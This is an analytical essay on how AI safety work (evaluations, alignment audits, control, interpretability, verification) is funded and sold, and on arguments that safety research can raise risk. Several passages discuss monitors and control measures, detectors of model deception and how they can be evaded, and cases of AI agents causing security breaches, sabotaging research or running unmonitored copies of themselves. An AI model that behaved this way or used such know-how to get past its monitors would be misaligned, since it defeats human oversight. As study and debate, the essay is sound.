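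A rule creates demand for the work it requires. The White House accord, though voluntary, has led six companies to look for external auditors. But if a rule requires an audit without defining a good one, a company can comply with a $200,000 audit as easily as with a thorough $2 million one, so the extra work in the thorough audit still has no buyer.

A method can also become a product. In May 2024, when it was a year old, Apollo Research (2024) described itself as an evaluation organisation with one team studying deception in models, another publishing interpretability papers, and a small policy team. Apollo now promotes Watcher, its monitor for AI agents, on its website, and paying customers influence which failures Watcher looks for.

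Finally, a measurement such as an audit score can become a training target. This change is the most likely to increase spillover, and it also makes the measurement less trustworthy.

### The categories in 2024 and late 2026

| Category | Year | Who did the work | Who paid | Who used it | What lacked a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2024 | Companies, METR, AISI | Companies, charities, British government | Companies, governments | Outside tests of internal use |
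| | 2026 | The same, plus hired auditors | The same | Companies, governments, network defenders | Repeat checks and follow-up |
| Alignment audits | 2024 | Anthropic, Apollo, academics | Anthropic, charities | Mostly researchers | Audits of models in use |
| | 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Apollo, Transluce | Companies, charities | Companies, before use or release | Finding well-hidden goals |
| Control | 2024 | Mostly Redwood Research | Charities | Mostly researchers | Nearly all of it |
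| | 2026 | Companies, Redwood, Apollo | Companies, their customers, charities | Companies and their customers | Public tests against hidden sabotage |
| Verification research | 2024 | Academics, policy institutes | Charities, universities | Policy researchers | Nearly all of it |
| | 2026 | The same, plus companies measuring themselves | Charities, companies | Policymakers, rival companies | Ways to catch a cheating developer |

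In 2024 a funder could reasonably have called all control research undersupplied. By late 2026 that is true of only some of it, mainly work that could embarrass a developer. Evaluations changed in a similar way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI policy research institute GovAI, observes that outside evaluators had until then mostly tested models before deployment and through external interfaces. Verification has changed least, probably because governments still have few rules to enforce.

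### Interpretability as a case

Interpretability, the study of models' internals, attracted safety researchers because those internals might reveal deception that isn't visible in a model's answers. In 2024 the field's commercial benefits were still indirect. Apollo's team was doing basic science and only beginning to explore how to test for deception by examining a model's internals.

Goodfire tried to make the benefits direct, while presenting its work as a contribution to safety. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* starts with a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter users extravagantly. OpenAI noticed the problem only when users complained, and Goodfire argues that the company's tests had given it little insight into what training was changing inside the model.

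In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, lists Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute among the company's partners and describes a platform for examining models, changing their behaviour and monitoring them in use. Some of the demand is unrelated to safety. Goodfire, for instance, studied the internals of a biological model and identified a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease.

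Goodfire also wants to use interpretability during training. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, proposes that they look at what each example would teach the model and let the model learn only part of that.

McGrath gives the example of a text that works through basic mathematics in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. Each text changes the model's parameters, and interpretability tools can split that change into labelled parts, some related to mathematics and some to pirates. A developer could then keep the mathematical parts and leave out the pirate ones. Simply deleting the pirate parts fails because the model learns the habit another way, but McGrath says that other algorithms work.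 A language model could even choose what to keep by applying a written set of principles to every example.

This alignment method could also make models more capable. McGrath expects models to learn from fewer examples, because a sentence of expert criticism contains much more information than a score. If a company needed only a tenth as much expert feedback to teach a model chemistry, it could teach the model more subjects for the same money. Goodfire has not shown a gain that large, but the aim of making training more efficient is enough to distinguish this work from a detector that nobody uses in training.

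McGrath concedes "a real tension" between training with interpretability and relying on it as an independent check. He suggests using some techniques for training and different ones for testing. He also cites Goodfire's work on invented facts, in which Prasad, Watts and colleagues used probes as a reward. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained could not improve its score by rearranging its own internals. After long training, the probes still detected false claims in the trained model too.

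This is encouraging, but the experiment dealt with invented facts in a fairly small model, which is an easier problem than deliberate concealment in a leading one. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam acknowledged that the techniques were immature and that developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models yet. Using separate tools for training and testing also helps only if the same deception doesn't get past both. If two detectors each miss 10% of deceptive models, 1% get past both when the misses are unrelated, but 5% do when half of the models that get past one also get past the other.

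OpenAI's interest in Goodfire grew out of the summer's incidents. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The price was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation, and Goodfire already had backing from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, also in The Information, reported that the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

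Mowshowitz relates that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. It then joined OpenAI's embedded pilot.

OpenAI doesn't neglect interpretability if it would consider paying $5 billion for Goodfire, an interpretability firm. The figure is weaker evidence of how much OpenAI would pay for safety, since a buyer would also get Goodfire's staff, training methods and work in biology. Goodfire has continued its public research despite its commercial success. Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its models and their training materials, describes how Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested repairs that kept the gains in capability.

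Interpretability tools that developers keep out of training, so that they remain a fair test, still lack a buyer, as do serious attempts to fool them. A firm that sells training methods has little commercial reason to hold back its best detector. A university group could do this work on open models, and an outside evaluator could keep some of its detectors secret from developers.

### Whether safety should become a business

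Some people in the field want many more companies like Goodfire, pointing to the money available. Investors put roughly $190 billion of venture capital into AI in 2025, whereas safety nonprofits depend on a few grantmakers and can lose their income suddenly. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022 ended a programme that had granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months. If Goodfire spent a tenth of the money it raised in February on research that no customer wanted, that would be $15 million.

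Supporters also value what a business learns from selling its product. It soon finds out whether anyone wants the product, whereas researchers can live on grants for years by persuading funders that a problem matters. By selling to many kinds of company, it also learns where AI is failing in practice. A product is easier to adopt than a paper, because an executive who knows nothing about deceptive models can still approve the budget for a monitor. Governments can also more easily require a safeguard that companies can already buy.

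Opponents think the problem then narrows to making products ready for release. A team that set out to keep very advanced AI under human control ends up testing and monitoring current models, which AI companies need to do anyway. The projects keep their names, so donors may not notice the change. Opponents compare this to making driverless cars safer, which is useful but puts more of them on the road sooner. They also worry that founders can find a good reason for each small step away from their original purpose. Their usual example is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

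Supporters answer that a few famous cases don't establish a pattern, and that grants distort research too, by rewarding whatever pleases grantmakers and conferences. Others doubt that making today's models safe and aligning much stronger ones are such separate problems. The same people may well have to do both, and by then they will already know how to work with AI companies.

The argument about information holds for faults that customers can see, such as a monitor's false alarms, but not for sabotage that the monitor misses. Opponents tend to overlook how many businesses would never use a safeguard unless someone packaged and supported it. A safety company can therefore do a lot of good on visible faults, but its success is a poor reason for charities to stop funding work on hidden ones.

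### Sorting projects by property

Since the same field can contain both kinds of work, a funder could ignore the field's name and ask three questions about each project. Who can use the result even if the developer objects? Will the researchers publish unfavorable findings? Who chooses what they investigate?

A regulator can justify blocking a release with a published test, but not with a private report to the developer. Developers can publish such tests themselves, as OpenAI did when it released data and code for measuring how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. Other developers and researchers can now build on these tests, although some of the tests depend on private or restricted data.

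Publication matters because developers control most of the evidence. After OpenAI fired three safety employees, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concluded that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, since outside researchers uncovered the German wiki episode before OpenAI disclosed it. But they could do so only because the agents had left traces on a public website. The choice of questions also matters, because a company can permit complete honesty about a subject on which it expects to do well.

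The rule helps with redundancy, because companies seldom want to pay for results that others can use against them. It doesn't help much with spillover. METR chooses its own questions and publishes its time-horizon graph, but critics blame the graph for attracting investment. A funder who uses the rule also has to ask what developers could train on and what investors would learn from the work.

Goodfire and Apollo are hard cases because both sell products, present their work as a defence against misaligned AI, and are working inside OpenAI. A funder who sorted by field or business model could hardly tell them apart. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will decide which improvements to make. Under the rule this is a service to the developer, so OpenAI should pay for it, even though it might prevent a disaster.

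Apollo's assessment fares better because regulators will be able to read its two reports, including any unfavourable findings. Apollo has less control over the questions, because OpenAI controls the access needed to answer them. A grant for this assessment could still buy something that OpenAI wouldn't buy on its own, whereas one to Apollo for Watcher would mostly subsidise a product.

Funders can turn the rule into contract terms. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports published at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are a start toward that standard. An assessor who leaves after six weeks can't check whether the company fixed the problems the assessor found.

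One objection is that a company can buy these properties too, by buying the organisation that has them. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, as it considered doing, it could have chosen the firm's research questions and decided what to publish. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports that OpenAI has also held early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. A company would spend less and attract less attention by hiring an evaluator's best staff, or by making the evaluator's future access depend on good relations.

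The properties can also stop being scarce for a better reason. After July 2026 OpenAI wanted credible critics enough to let some in, so even independent publication may be undersupplied only at certain times. It will probably stay scarce longer than most methods, though, because a company benefits from a good monitor as soon as it works, while every damaging report hurts it, however many it has already allowed.

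Funders can protect part of what they pay for by requiring researchers to release methods and data under a licence that no later owner can withdraw. They can also require an evaluator to hand the project to a nonprofit if an AI company buys the evaluator. But these terms can't guarantee that the next audit will be independent, because the people best able to do it might by then work for the company they used to audit.

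## Whether passing both tests makes research worth doing

A project passes both tests if companies wouldn't do it anyway and it does little to make AI more capable, but plenty of useless projects pass. Suppose a group spends a year cataloguing the spelling mistakes of GPT-2, a language model that hardly anyone still uses. No company would do this work, and nobody could use it to train a better model. But the project is worth nothing, because *V*, the value of having the research in use for a month, is zero.

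Research can also fail a test and still be worth doing. Suppose every company would build a certain safeguard by April, so *p* is 1, but an outside group finishes it in March. If a company deploys a dangerous system that month, *V* might be 50. The one-month lead would then be worth 50, more than the 31.2 of the neglected method for checking companies' claims. Research with spillover can also reduce risk overall. Suppose another safeguard lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points but brings powerful AI forward by ten days, and each day raises the chance by 0.002 points. The overall risk still falls by 0.08 points.

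Neither test covers everything people do with the research afterwards. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch observes that researchers would like a field that is certain to help humanity, so that they needn't worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. Critch argues that no such field exists, because the effect of an idea always depends on who applies it and how. Three other arguments support a stronger claim, that safety research can increase the danger even when it works as intended.

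### Failures that might have alarmed governments

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, the September 2026 essay that makes the argument about commercial demand, also makes one about warning signs:

1. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risks of AI.
2. This awareness leads to more safety effort, including regulation.
3. Safety work that prevents visible failures reduces awareness, so other safety effort falls.
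4. The effort that seems adequate to the failures people have seen probably won't be enough once AI can take over the world, when a failure may come too late to serve as a warning.
5. Preventing small failures before then is therefore useless or slightly harmful.

The essay compares this process to a jerky thermostat that can overshoot. It then divides the future into three phases. In the first, AI can't take over even if nobody restrains it. In the second, only control measures stop it from taking over. In the third, it can take over despite them, so people are safe only if it is aligned or accepts correction.

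On this view, companies would ideally leave control measures off in the first phase and turn them on in the second. Researchers could meanwhile develop the measures in secret, though the essay leaves open whether to publish them. Audits for misalignment raise awareness, but they can also catch a problem before it becomes a bigger warning, so the essay mostly favours them from the second phase onwards. Dangerous-capability evaluations should do better, because a result like AISI's on Zero Energy can alarm people without preventing any failure. The essay explicitly exempts research on verifying treaties, which has little effect on how many failures happen or how visible they are. It recommends funding this research and political advocacy, so that plans are ready when a large warning comes.

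The advice on control is hard to follow because nobody will know exactly when the second phase begins. Suppose that using control too early does 1 unit of harm through lost warnings, and that lacking it in the second phase does 100. A company should then start using control as soon as the chance of being in the second phase exceeds about 1%.

An earlier post, *AI control may increase existential risk*, made a similar case. It compared control to a dam that holds back ten-year floods but not fifty-year ones. The dam makes people feel safe enough to build houses by the river, so the big flood does more damage. The post also argued that incidents stopped by control would probably change little, because the company would announce only that its safety systems had worked.

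One critic replied that the most dangerous failures would be invisible from outside. If an AI sabotages research or secretly runs an unmonitored copy of itself within the company, nobody will get a warning, even without control. The author expected accidents to range smoothly from small to catastrophic, while the critic expected few deadly public accidents until AI had a real chance of taking over. If the critic is right, control prevents few useful warnings.

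Another commenter thought it "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. In the dam analogy, that would mean letting existing houses flood for fear that people would build more. The author replied that they were not asking anyone to create warnings deliberately. But a funder who withholds money from a safeguard so that warnings continue is still accepting harm to people who never agreed to it.

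Events other than accidents can also serve as warnings. Thompson (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that dozens of politicians around the world called for new AI safety rules after a researcher left Anthropic over safety fears. This happened within weeks of the revelations about Hugging Face, so a resignation in a quieter year might have had less effect.

Calls for rules may also achieve little. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* defines a convincing warning as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. The White House accord that followed the summer's incidents did not stop development.

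### Publishing a flaw or quietly fixing it

Suppose an auditor finds that a model is likely to break into other companies' systems. If nobody acts, the break-in will do 10 units of harm. It will also raise the chance of good regulation by 3 percentage points, and good regulation would prevent 1,000 units of harm. The break-in therefore has an expected benefit of 30 units and a net benefit of 30 − 10 = 20. A quiet fix prevents the 10 units of harm but loses the 30 units of expected benefit, which is the concern raised in the September essay.

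If the auditor publishes the flaw and the company fixes it, there is no break-in, and the report may still alarm people. Publishing is better than letting the break-in happen if the report raises the chance of good regulation by more than 2 percentage points, about two thirds as much as a real break-in would.

A company's own report may understate how bad an incident was. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a progress report on the book of that name, notes that the public learned only in August that events at OpenAI had been much worse than the first announcements implied. An independent auditor who can publish is therefore more likely to create a public warning, whereas one who reports only to the developer helps to remove it. Control research can also have either effect, because a company can publish or hide the misbehavior its monitors catch.

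The sums also depend on alarm producing good policy. If the break-in raised the chance of good regulation by only 1 percentage point, its benefit would equal its harm. Any chance of bad regulation, such as a law that requires only superficial audits and blocks stricter ones, would then make the break-in harmful overall.

If the company would have fixed the flaw within two months anyway, an outsider's fix can prevent only two months of warnings, so the argument hardly matters. It matters more for fixes that companies wouldn't make for years, which are the ones that pass the redundancy test. Even for those fixes, the essay calls the work only "a bit harmful", because without it a smaller, earlier warning might have led somebody to do the same work.

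### Safeguards that only careful companies adopt

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* reaches its conclusion from four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster, partly because they attract more investment.
2. Companies with higher safety standards develop AI more slowly.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe than cautious ones.
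4. Without a strong push for regulation, cautious companies adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers propose.

Each new safeguard therefore puts cautious companies further behind, and the gap grows by itself. According to the post, when policy is weak, strong safety research is worse than weak safety research, because weak research leaves cautious companies close enough for a lucky breakthrough to put them ahead. The best outcome combines strong research with rules that bind everyone.

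The argument depends on how much safeguards slow a company down. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that the more a safety method burdens developers, the stronger their incentive to skip it. An extreme example is limiting AI to the capabilities it had in 2010, which would be safe but which many developers would refuse to do.

Some voluntary measures are far less burdensome. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a promise by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last, the new model would have finished those 14 days' work in about 11.7 days, so Anthropic would lose 2.3 days per model. With four such models a year, it would fall about nine days behind a rival that makes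 no such promise. A 60-day wait would put it 40 days behind each year.

Carelessness can also cause delays. OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face incident was longer than those nine days. The post argues in response that an advanced misaligned AI may not reveal itself until it is too late. It also considers whether customers and investors might reward safer companies. It says that investors probably don't care much about safety, and that the safety customers pay for, such as protection from data leaks, may have little to do with preventing catastrophes.

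The argument is most convincing against research that adds to a careful company's burdens. Research that makes safeguards easier to adopt can have the opposite effect. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that companies need a lead over their rivals to take burdensome precautions. If a company is three months ahead and a safeguard would delay it by four, it would lose its lead by adopting the safeguard. If researchers cut the delay to two months, the company can adopt the safeguard and stay ahead, and less careful companies have less reason to refuse it.

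The value of control research therefore depends largely on whether it makes monitoring cheaper. Evaluations and audits mostly slow the companies that agree to them and act on the results, although outsiders can test any model on sale, including a reckless company's. The argument most favors verification research, because it helps governments hold every company to the same rules. But verification research doesn't change which companies adopt safeguards until a government makes such rules.

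### The doomed rock climber

A third argument comes from three philosophers, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk. Their argument about AI has the same form:

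1. AI will at some point fail badly, for instance in an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures make us expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

These premises imply that we shouldn't provide such safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle that is surprisingly hard to solve, and they don't extend it to all safety work. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

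The talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* gives a reason to believe the third premise. Developers have no incentive to deploy a badly aligned system, but a partly aligned one is useful enough to deploy before anyone can trust it. The speaker calls this the "ditch of danger".

The conclusion depends heavily on whether failure is certain. Suppose the first failure would do 10 units of harm without a safety measure and 40 with it. If failure is certain either way, the measure quadruples the harm. If the measure instead reduces the chance of ever failing to *q*, expected harm is 40*q*, which is less than 10 whenever *q* is below 1/4.

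Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to keep improving faster than the danger grows. If the later failure would do 4,000 units of harm, *q* would have to be below 1 in 400. They doubt that safety can keep up, because it relies on fallible people and gets harder to improve as it nears perfection. Even a brief period in which safety falls behind could be disastrous. But they concede that if the possible damage has a limit, the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause that much. After that, delaying a failure doesn't make it worse and gives people more time.

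The second premise is also doubtful, because it judges safety measures by the first failure alone. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. They accept that you should save it here, but add that the village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself. If the chance of that is above about 7%, letting the village be destroyed saves lives on average. The case against safety measures then becomes another version of the warning-signs argument and depends on the same uncertain guesses about how people respond to disasters.

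Readers of a forum post about Cappelen and colleagues' paper raised problems with the third premise. One objected that many safety advocates mainly want to pause AI development, which would keep AI from becoming more powerful. Another found the argument excellent but noted that people seem to be rushing ahead even without promising ways to align AI. If AI will become just as powerful without safety research, withholding that research achieves nothing.

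The argument doesn't apply to verification research that supports a pause. Nor does it apply to evaluations and audits when their results stop a release, but it does when a developer uses them to repair a model just well enough to deploy it. Control can both help AI become more powerful and limit the damage when it fails. Cappelen and colleagues allow for such cases. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be worth having.

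In a separate paper, *AI Survival Stories*, Hawthorne, Cappelen and Simon Goldstein write that people who hope for a ban on more powerful AI should use accidents to win support for it, while people who hope to keep powerful AI under human oversight should try very hard to prevent accidents. These strategies are partly compatible, because some accidents will probably happen despite everyone's efforts, and campaigners can use those without letting others happen.
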